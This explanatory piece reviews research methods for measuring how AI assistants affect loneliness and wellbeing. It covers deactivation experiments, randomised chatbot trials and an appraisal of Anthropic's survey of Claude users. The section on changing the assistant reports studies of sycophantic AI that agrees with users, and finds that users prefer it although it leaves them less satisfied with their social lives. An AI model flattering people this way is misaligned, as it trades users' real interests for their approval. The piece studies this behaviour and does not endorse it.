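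Only some members of the cohort need to donate their usage logs. If 500 do, the researchers can estimate how reliable self-reported use is and correct the result for the whole cohort. With a reliability of 0.4, an observed slope of −0.04 becomes −0.04 / 0.4 = −0.10. The correction also makes the confidence interval at least two and a half times as wide, and it assumes that members who don't donate make similar errors in reporting their use.

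The main drawback is that people drop out at each step. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* started with 1,254 members of a panel that records web browsing. By March 2025, 1,102 were still active members, 992 had agreed to share their individual data, and 900 had been active that month. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the last survey shared records of their ChatGPT use.

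People who donate their data may also differ from those who don't, as the Character.AI study found. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is more reassuring. Its researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users for their history on the survey site Prolific, and the 425 who provided it had used ChatGPT about as much as the rest. However, both groups had already taken part in an earlier round of data donation, so the result is weak evidence about people who refuse from the start.

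Logs also have gaps. Pew Research Center (2025) warns that its browsing data left out apps and may have missed work devices. A download from ChatGPT doesn't include someone's use of Claude or Character.AI, so researchers should ask in the survey which assistants people use and request records from each.

Participants also need to be paid. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each person who completed all their surveys. Paying 6,900 people that amount once a year would cost about $154,000 annually, plus any extra payment for logs and the cost of staff and secure storage. Chat histories are sensitive and may contain secrets about people who never agreed to take part. For most questions about how much people use AI, researchers need only the number and timing of messages, so participants can keep the text of their conversations to themselves.

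## Randomised experiments that give or take away the assistant

Even a cohort with perfect usage logs can't rule out confounding, but random assignment can. Since randomly chosen groups start out alike on average, each shows roughly how the other would have fared:

difference between the groups' averages = average effect of the assignment + chance

Researchers have to compare the groups as they were assigned, including people who ignored their instructions. People who manage two weeks without AI may differ from those who give in on the third day, so comparing only those who followed their instructions would bring confounding back.

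### The comparison decides what the result means

The measured effect of an assistant depends on what it is compared with. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the right comparison for learning what AI use does to people is whatever they would otherwise have done. In one experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about as much with GPT-3 as with the stranger, and it did not fall in the other two groups. A company with these data could truthfully report either that its chatbot reduces loneliness more than YouTube does or that it does no better than a stranger.

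For factual questions, the usual alternative to an assistant is a search engine. Tappin cites a study in which people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the internet.

Longer trials have used other comparisons. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games for three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness. Because both groups had a daily task, the trial measured only the chatbot's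 effect beyond that of having such a task.

Real alternatives are a mixture. Suppose that an evening with an assistant lowers loneliness by 0.10 points, an evening with a friend lowers it by 0.30, and an evening alone doesn't change it. If 30% of users would otherwise have seen a friend and the rest would have been alone, the assistant's average benefit is

0.10 − (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0) = 0.01

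If 40% would have seen a friend, the result is −0.02, so the assistant leaves people slightly lonelier than they would have been without it. Researchers rarely know these percentages, but they don't need them in a deactivation experiment, which takes the assistant away and lets people choose their own replacement.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran such an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They accepted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, browsed mainly with Chrome and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. Few had come to ChatGPT mainly for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity.

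A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages to detect use on a phone. Blocking many services matters because people who lose one assistant can switch to another. If a company blocked only its own product, the experiment would partly compare that product with its rivals.

Participants completed a survey at the start and four more during the study, along with 11 short daily questionnaires about their mood, social contact and work. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations, after subtracting their differences at the start.

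| Outcome | 14-day group minus one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it widened over the two weeks. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change detectably. The benefits were social, so measuring only mood would have missed them.

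People's written answers suggest how this could happen. In the 14-day group, 18.8% described seeking more contact with others, and 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as asking relatives for recipes. An assistant that people use only for chores can still replace small conversations. But 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

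The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues did not adjust that p-value for testing other outcomes, because they had registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis. They had planned to compare loneliness only at the start and end, but their main analysis used all five surveys. An analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

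Of the people in the 14-day group who finished the study, 81% complied fully. If the partial break had no effect on the others, the effect of a complete break would be about −0.10 / 0.81 = −0.12. That probably overcorrects, since a single message counted as a violation.

OpenAI helped to pay the participants through a research grant, but it had no say in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the result did not favour ChatGPT.

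### Why the control group gave up AI for a day

Zhao and colleagues had their control group stop using AI for one day, rather than carry on as usual, to reduce demand effects and to keep people in both groups equally likely to finish the study. Everyone installed the same blocking software and agreed to give up AI for pay, so people in the control group could not easily tell that they were the comparison.

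The disguise works less well after the first day, because for most of the study one group knows it is going without AI and the other knows it has AI back. Someone who has given up a useful tool for two weeks may want to believe that going without it did them good. This could matter for an effect of 0.10, since the bounds on demand effects in economics experiments averaged 0.13, though for quite different tasks.

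Emotional state did not change, which is some evidence against a general urge to report benefits, since people who wanted to please the researchers could also have said they felt happier. However, the surveys asked a lot about social life, so participants may have guessed that the researchers expected a difference there.

The experiment estimates the effect of a 14-day break compared with a one-day break rather than no break. If a single day has a lasting effect, the estimate slightly understates the benefit of the longer break.

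It did not prevent unequal dropout either. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the two-week study, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Money may explain this, because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. A rough calculation shows how much the gap could matter. If the control group had finished at the higher rate, the missing people would have made up

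(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 13.5%

of its finishers. To produce a false effect of 0.10, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.10 / 0.135 = 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the control participants who stayed. That is a large difference, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, though it could explain part of it.

### Reported and logged use after the break

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. They had been free to use AI again, but the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the effect had grown, because the confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.03 and fewer people answered. The 14-day group also felt more competent and freer to make their own choices, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the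 break.

A lasting effect would make sense if the 14-day group had kept using AI less. They reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group, a significant difference. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time.

There are several possible explanations:

- The logged estimate is very imprecise. For time spent, its p-value of 0.80 implies an interval from about −1.0 to +0.8, which includes both no difference and a drop as large as the one people reported.
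- The records covered only ChatGPT, so people may have cut back on other assistants.
- The people who shared records may have changed their habits less than those who didn't.
- People who had just spent two weeks avoiding AI may have believed, or wanted to say, that they now used it less.

If the last explanation is right, the loneliness result would also be in doubt, because a break from AI that changes how people describe their use may also change how they describe their social lives. Records from every assistant, for more of the participants, would help distinguish these explanations.

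### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers can also assign people to use an assistant. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a four-week trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Participants had to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. According to Phang and colleagues, 2,539 people joined but only 981 finished, although finishing earned them $100.

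The outcomes were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that interferes with life. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they could not detect changes in either during that week.

Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused the small average falls in loneliness and socialising over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

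The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent chatting. That adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, while users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Someone who spends five minutes a day is therefore a fairly heavy user in the text group but a light user in the voice group. If people chat longer when they are having a bad month, comparing five-minute users across the two groups will make voice look better even if it has no effect. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

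People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjustment for where they started, but this is only a correlation. To test whether time spent causes these differences, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to, say, five minutes a day and others to thirty, and compare the groups by assigned time, not actual use.

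Assigned use may also have different effects from chosen use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analyses the same trial. More than 40% of the conversations in the personal-topic group involved emotional support, a much higher share than in the other groups, but many people in that group were following a daily prompt. The paper's title suggests that a trial of assigned conversations can miss a benefit for people who choose to seek support. Researchers could test this by randomising whether people get to choose their topic.

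### Changing the assistant instead of removing it

Comparing versions of an assistant has a practical advantage, because participants needn't know which one they have. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans that used this design. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them (a sycophantic AI), a neutral one or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI.

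Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with other people or feel worse day to day. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic AI from the three. A company that relied on user preference would therefore favour the version that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

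Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory outcome, though, so the result needs repeating. The prompts also concerned questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement is most likely to do harm. Comparing AI users with the group without AI can't show whether AI helps overall, because that group had no task between the first and last surveys. A difference could come from the AI or from thinking about one's problems 12 times.

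In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

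After a month, the difference in emotional health between people with the warmer versions and people with the colder ones was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a meaningful average effect over this period is unlikely. But the warmer versions improved people's mood right after a chat by 2.5 points out of 100. They also increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6.0 points and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8. A company that measured only mood at the end of a chat, which is one of the easiest things for it to measure, would have seen a benefit that did not show up in emotional health after a month.

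Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic of conversation. People assigned to discuss personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss British politics. This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group was better off and the personal group was about the same. That suggests the personal group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, but the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies.

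In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advice group said they had followed the AI's advice, but the advice group's wellbeing was no better than the control group's (difference −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

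The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being". The trial supports this only in comparison with chatting to the same AI about hobbies. It had no group who asked a friend or kept the problem to themselves, so the advice could be better or worse than those alternatives.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. The study did not randomise who followed advice. Luettgau and colleagues note that people who say they followed it may also be inclined to report feeling better because they think the study expects it.

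### Volunteers, short trials and other people's AI use

People in a deactivation experiment will know that they have lost their assistant. Researchers could ask the control group to give up something equally noticeable, such as a favourite news site, for two weeks. Both groups would then expect some benefit from a break, and both would probably spend less time on a screen. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 9.2% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from using a device less, which might not be an effect of AI in particular.

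The volunteers are a narrower group than the users. Someone whose job depends on ChatGPT, or who relies on it for company every night, may not give it up for $40 a week. If abstaining makes willing people less lonely and unwilling people lonelier, the experiment will measure only the benefit. Randomly varying the payment offered to each person would show whether the effect changes as more reluctant users join.

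The trials are also short. None described here lasted longer than about five weeks, including follow-up, and most companionship or reliance takes longer to develop. After giving up an assistant, people might need months to rebuild a friendship or recover a skill, or they might enjoy the break at first and tire of it later. Zhao and colleagues found a larger benefit for people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer, which fits the idea that effects build up, but they did not randomise how long people had used it.

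Finally, one person's break doesn't show what happens when everyone uses AI. A participant who gives up ChatGPT can ask a colleague for help, but that colleague may have stopped expecting questions because everyone else asks an assistant. Tappin gives the example of a friend who is too busy with their own chatbot to talk. If AI use has made other people less available, a person who stops while others continue will recover only part of what they lost, and the experiment will understate the harm. It could also understate the benefits, for example if colleagues who use AI have more time to help.

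To measure such effects, researchers have to randomise whole workplaces, classes or groups of friends. This takes more people, because members of a group resemble each other. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between members' outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Randomising whole workplaces of 20 people, with a correlation of 0.05 between coworkers' outcomes, multiplies the required sample by 1.95. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would then take about 3,060 people (153 workplaces) in each group instead of 1,570 people. Researchers could also vary the share of people who give up AI, from a few in some workplaces to nearly everyone in others. Comparing people who kept their assistant across those workplaces would show how their coworkers' AI use affects them.

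## Judging a published study: Anthropic's survey of Claude users

A survey can be informative if its questions, sample and analysis are sound, though it can't support the causal claims that a randomised experiment can. Anthropic's study of 2 December 2026 is worth appraising because it combines a questionnaire, interviews and usage logs.

### What Anthropic did

In March 2026, 2,192 Claude users answered a questionnaire, and 624 answered it again in September. Anthropic scored their answers for life satisfaction, capability (confidence in their own skills), self-knowledge (how well they know what they think and why) and relationships. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, traces the scores to self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel competent, free to choose and close to others. A fifth score, intentionality,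 covered whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use.

Anthropic compared the March answers with 28 days of usage logs. It also drew on interviews, including 535 about skills and 578 about relationships.

It is less clear who conducted the interviews. 凤凰网 calls them "AI深度访谈", which can mean in-depth interviews by an AI or about AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews in Anthropic's study of 80,508 users, so Claude may have conducted these too. Claude did some of the analysis, rating how positive people sounded about AI in their interviews. 虎嗅网 says Anthropic sorted people's remarks about their skills, which could mean its staff or Claude did it.

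### What Anthropic found

How much people used Claude.ai, the chat version of Claude, was almost unrelated to their wellbeing. This held for active minutes, active days, number of conversations and how long they had been users. Heavier use of Claude Code, a programming tool, went with slightly higher life satisfaction and capability.

Intentionality was more closely linked to wellbeing. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common:

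| Wellbeing score | Correlation with intentionality | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

In March, 86% of respondents said that using AI was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, though 38% sometimes used it out of habit.

Among the 624 who returned, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and the other three wellbeing scores did not change significantly. Three accounts report a fall of 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, and all three describe it as three times the overall fall. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) and 虎嗅网 give that figure for the whole capability score, while 凤凰网 attributes it to a single question about learning new skills. The figure almost certainly refers to the whole score, because 0.27 is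 three times the 0.09 fall in average capability, while the score on the new-skills question fell by 0.12.

People sounded more cheerful in the interviews about skills. According to 虎嗅网, 80% of people said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, 29% had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% said a skill had got worse. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 25% mentioned a skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. In the interviews about relationships, 48% said AI had changed nothing, 7% had begun turning to AI for help instead of to other people, and 5% described friction or distance.

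### Whether the questions measure wellbeing

Anthropic wrote its own survey questions. Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Allem is right about life satisfaction and relationships, which have established scales, but a ready-made scale for deliberate use of AI would have been harder to find.

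The questionnaire's Cronbach's alpha was between 0.60 and 0.69, according to 凤凰网, which is rather low. If the capability score consists of the four statements that 虎嗅网 lists, those alphas correspond to average correlations of only about 0.27 to 0.36 between pairs of statements. But random noise weakens correlations, so it can't explain the link with intentionality. If intentionality and self-knowledge each have a reliability of 0.65, the correlation without noise would be

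0.36 / √(0.65 × 0.65) ≈ 0.55

The overlap between the intentionality and self-knowledge scores is a bigger problem. The intentionality questions ask whether people have thought about their use of AI and can control it. The self-knowledge questions ask whether they rely on their own judgement and know why they hold their views. A reflective person will probably agree with all of these, so part of the 0.36 correlation may come from measuring the same trait twice. This objection applies less to the link with relationships because the questions have less in common.

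The capability score also mixes how able people feel with how fast they are improving. One statement is about taking on bigger challenges than a year ago, and another is about continually gaining knowledge and skills. Scores on the second fell the most, and Anthropic suggests people may have felt their progress slowing. Someone who learned a lot in spring and less in autumn could score lower without becoming less able.

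The score could also miss a real loss of skill. People who had handed a skill to AI, or said one of their skills had got worse, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic says this may be because people have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided will keep a high score as long as Claude is available. Anthropic did not test what people could do without AI, so the study can't show whether their skills declined.

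### Who asked and who interpreted the answers

The four wellbeing scores came from a questionnaire that participants filled in themselves, so they avoided the pressure of telling the assistant directly that it had harmed them. They could still have given answers that were generous to the company whose product they use. This matters most for the finding that use and wellbeing were unrelated, because more generous answers from heavier users could hide a real harm.

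The interview results need more caution. If Claude asked people what AI had done to their skills, some of them may have softened their complaints. Claude then rated 80% of participants as positive about AI, 15% as neutral and about 6% as negative. A simple check would be to ask people to rate their own attitude on a plain form and compare their ratings with Claude's. Without such a check, the 80% is best read as Claude's impression of how people talked.

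The ratio of skill gains to losses also depends on whether one counts descriptions or people. Of the 1,221 descriptions of skills in the interviews, 66% concerned a gain and 9% a loss, a ratio of about seven to one. Counting people instead, 80% reported at least one gain and 15% at least one loss, or about five to one. Both counts are correct, but neither treats skills that people handed to AI as losses. Those skills may fade later if they go unused.

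The gains may be less secure than they sound. The skill depended on AI in 69% of the descriptions of new skills and 39% of the descriptions of improved skills. 凤凰网 misreported the first figure as 69% of people.

The same skill can improve for some users and decline for others. Line-by-line coding came up 125 times. People described it as a new skill in 31% of cases, as something they had handed to AI in 32%, and as a skill that was getting worse in 17%. Anthropic suspects that beginners gained access to programming while experienced programmers stopped practising. An average across both groups could show little change even if one gained and the other lost.

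### The moments and the people

Two questionnaires six months apart suit something that changes slowly, such as confidence in one's skills. They can't show how people feel during or after a session with Claude, and two rounds are too few to separate a lasting decline from one unusual month. Many young people start a course or a job in September, for example, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could have affected how capable they felt.

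凤凰网 describes the participants as active users, so the study probably missed people who had tried Claude and stopped using it. Allem also questioned whether the results apply to people beyond the sample. Surveying more of the same kinds of users would not resolve that question.

The September results have a larger gap, since only 624 of the 2,192 participants (28%) returned. The change in capability for the whole group is

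overall change = 0.285 × (−0.09) + 0.715 × change among those who left

The first term is about −0.026. If capability rose by 0.04 points among those who left, equivalent to one in 25 of them moving up by one point, the two terms would cancel and the overall change would be zero. If their capability instead fell by 0.24, the overall fall would be 0.20, more than twice the published figure. A fall of 0.24 is quite possible, because it is smaller than the fall among the young people who returned.

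The published fall compares the same 624 people at both times, so dropout can't have created it by changing who was in the average. It describes those people accurately, apart from any error in their answers, but dropout prevents applying it to the other 1,568.

Anthropic is better placed than most researchers to investigate this. It has the March scores of everyone who dropped out of the study, so it can check whether they started out less capable or less satisfied than those who stayed. If participants agreed, the logs could also show whether the dropouts stopped using Claude or just ignored the second questionnaire. Neither check would show how they felt in September, but a short paid survey of about a hundred of them, chosen at random, would help.

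### The missing comparison group

Anthropic compared its participants with the public, using the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes and beliefs. About 70% of participants said their lives were going well or very well, roughly in line with that survey's respondents in the United States and worldwide. The comparison is a useful rough check that the sample was not unusually unhappy.

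If Claude users are as satisfied with their lives as the general public, that doesn't show that Claude has no effect. Users of a paid programming tool may earn more than average, and people with higher incomes tend to be more satisfied with their lives. If Claude users would otherwise have been more satisfied than the public, an equal score could mean that Claude made them less satisfied. A fair comparison needs people of similar age, income and work who don't use Claude to answer the same questions in the same months.

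A comparison group of people who don't use AI would also help to explain the fall among young people. If the scores of 18- to 24-year-olds in that group had fallen by 0.20 points between March and September, AI or other differences between the groups could account for only 0.07 points of the 0.27-point fall among users. If the non-users' scores had not changed, the start of term would be a much less convincing explanation.

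Anthropic's study doesn't conflict with an earlier survey in which daily AI users were more likely than others to be depressed, although Faisal says Anthropic's data suggests the opposite. The earlier survey compared daily users with people who used AI less or not at all, while everyone in Anthropic's study used Claude.

The study also can't settle whether giving up AI would help, because Anthropic only observed people who had chosen how much to use Claude, whereas Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to stop. If people with fuller social lives also have more work to give Claude, heavier use could do some harm without being correlated with worse relationships.

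### How well the analysis holds up

The finding about the amount of use is probably the study's most solid result. It relies on logs, which avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own use. With about 2,000 people, Anthropic had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.06. A strong straight-line association between Claude.ai use and any of the four scores is therefore unlikely in this sample.

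But the logs covered Claude alone, and a light user of Claude may spend every evening on another assistant. If Claude use captured half of the variation in people's total AI use, a true correlation of −0.08 with total use would appear as

−0.08 × √0.5 ≈ −0.06

which is at the edge of what the study could detect.

The evidence about the heaviest users is much weaker. Anthropic did not find significantly lower wellbeing among the top 5% or top 1% of users by amount of use, but noted that these groups were small. If it ranked people within its own sample, the top 1% was about 22 people, and the analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. 凤凰网 nevertheless presents this result as proof that the heaviest users are unharmed.

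The same caution applies to changes over time. Changes in Claude use were mostly unrelated to changes in wellbeing, but only 624 people contributed to this analysis. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.11. Noise in the scores makes the task harder. If a wellbeing score has a reliability of 0.65 and correlates at 0.5 between rounds, the change in it has a reliability of

(0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30

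A true correlation of 0.15 between changes in use and changes in wellbeing would then appear as about 0.08, and the study would probably miss it. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall in capability, but that is weaker than evidence that they didn't explain it.

Anthropic deserves credit for dealing with people who mark everything high, a problem that many surveys ignore. After it corrected for this habit, intentionality was still clearly linked to self-knowledge and relationships, but the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened. The marker-question formula gives an idea of the scale. If generous marking alone produced a correlation of 0.10 between any two scores, 0.36 would become

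(0.36 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.29

while the 0.17 for life satisfaction would become 0.08.

Age could explain some of what remains. Average intentionality rose from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over, and 凤凰网 reports that the youngest group also had the lowest score on all four wellbeing measures. Suppose age correlates at 0.25 with intentionality and at 0.20 with self-knowledge. Among people of the same age, the uncorrected correlation of 0.36 would be

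(0.36 − 0.25 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.25²) × (1 − 0.20²)) ≈ 0.33

With the same assumptions, 0.17 would fall to 0.13. So age probably can't explain the link with self-knowledge, but the link with life satisfaction could become very small once we account for both generous marking and age.

None of these corrections shows whether the way people use AI affects their wellbeing or the other way around. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open it without thinking when they could have asked a friend. In both explanations, the person's state affects how they use AI. If so, advice to use AI more deliberately would do little for their wellbeing.

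The same problem affects the finding about attitudes. Some people felt that AI extended what they could do, while others were resigned to it. One participant missed writing code by hand but saw no way back. 凤凰网 reports that the most resigned people scored nearly one point lower on life satisfaction and 1.05 points lower on relationships. It writes as if resignation had caused the scores to fall sharply, but people who were already unhappy may well feel resigned about many things, including AI.

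The fall in capability is statistically significant, but it was one of four changes that Anthropic tested. If nothing had really changed, and the four scores were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

unless the test allowed for this. The pattern by age makes pure chance less likely. Two of the intentionality questions also fell significantly, the ones about feeling in control and about having made a considered choice, although the overall intentionality score did not. A further round could show whether these are early signs of a problem or just noise.

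Anthropic handled some subgroup results carefully. Men who used Claude more for emotional support tended to rate their capability lower, while women showed no clear pattern. Anthropic noted that the difference between men and women was not significant, so the result doesn't show that emotional support from AI is bad for men in particular. It also found that flattering replies were more common in women's conversations than in men's (8% against 2.6% in spring), but adjusting for the kinds of conversation people had reduced the per-user gap from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3.

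By September, the rates of flattery had dropped to 1% and 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks its own work was part of the reason. This improvement meant that participants were using a different product in the second round. If less flattery makes people judge their abilities more soberly, it could have lowered the capability score. No one has tested this, and doing so would have required a comparison group of people who kept the older version.

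### The company's interest in the result

Anthropic chose the questions, held the logs, analysed the answers and published the result. The team responsible also works on the product. According to Anthropic's page about the team, it uses what it learns to change Claude's behaviour and improve the company's products, so the people who tune Claude could come to treat these wellbeing scores as a target.

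The main conclusion also suits Anthropic. If how people use Claude matters more than how much they use it, the company has little reason to discourage heavy use, and responsibility shifts towards the user. According to Faisal, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University pointed out this conflict of interest but considered the results consistent with his own observations. He thinks what people do with AI matters more to their mental health than the time they spend on it. His agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't replace having an outside team repeat the study.

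Anthropic published results unfavorable to itself, including the fall in capability, the steeper fall among young people and the difference in flattery between women and men. It also stated most of the study's limits. It acknowledged that an observational study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. It disclosed that it wrote the questions and that their internal consistency was moderate. It also said that the sample may be biased and that the study had no comparison group of non-users and no objective tests of skill. It warned that averages may hide people whose experiences differ sharply. These disclosures make the study easier to judge fairly, but the limits still apply.

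Anthropic plans to follow young people beyond its own users, which would address the most worrying result. Having people outside Anthropic choose some of the questions would help even more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions rather than outside researchers' questions.

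### The appraisal in one table

| Question to ask | What this study did | What the answer permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Do the questions measure wellbeing? | Used Anthropic's own questions, with an alpha of 0.60 to 0.69 | How people see their lives and abilities, but not how skilled they are |
| Who asked? | Used a self-completed questionnaire, plus interviews that Claude may have conducted | The questionnaire scores deserve more trust than the interview percentages |
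| Who interpreted the answers? | Had Claude rate attitudes to AI | 80% sounded positive to Claude |
| When did people answer? | Surveyed them in March and September | Change between two dates, which may be partly seasonal |
| Who took part? | Recruited people who used Claude | Little about former users or people who never used Claude |
| Who came back? | Kept 624 of 2,192 (28%) | Capability fell slightly among those who returned; the change in the whole group is unknown |
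| How did it measure use? | Matched answers to 28 days of Claude logs | A strong association with the amount of Claude.ai use is unlikely; total AI use could still matter |
| Compared with whom? | Used public survey data, with no matched group of non-users | Participants were about as satisfied as the public, which doesn't show whether Claude helped or harmed them |
| Could answering habits explain the links? | Corrected for people who mark everything high | Deliberate use goes with self-knowledge and better relationships; the other two links are less certain |
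| Can it show cause? | Observed people without assigning anyone to use or give up Claude | Nothing about whether using AI more deliberately would improve anyone's wellbeing |
| Who gains from the result? | Anthropic designed, ran and published the study | The reassuring findings need an independent repeat |
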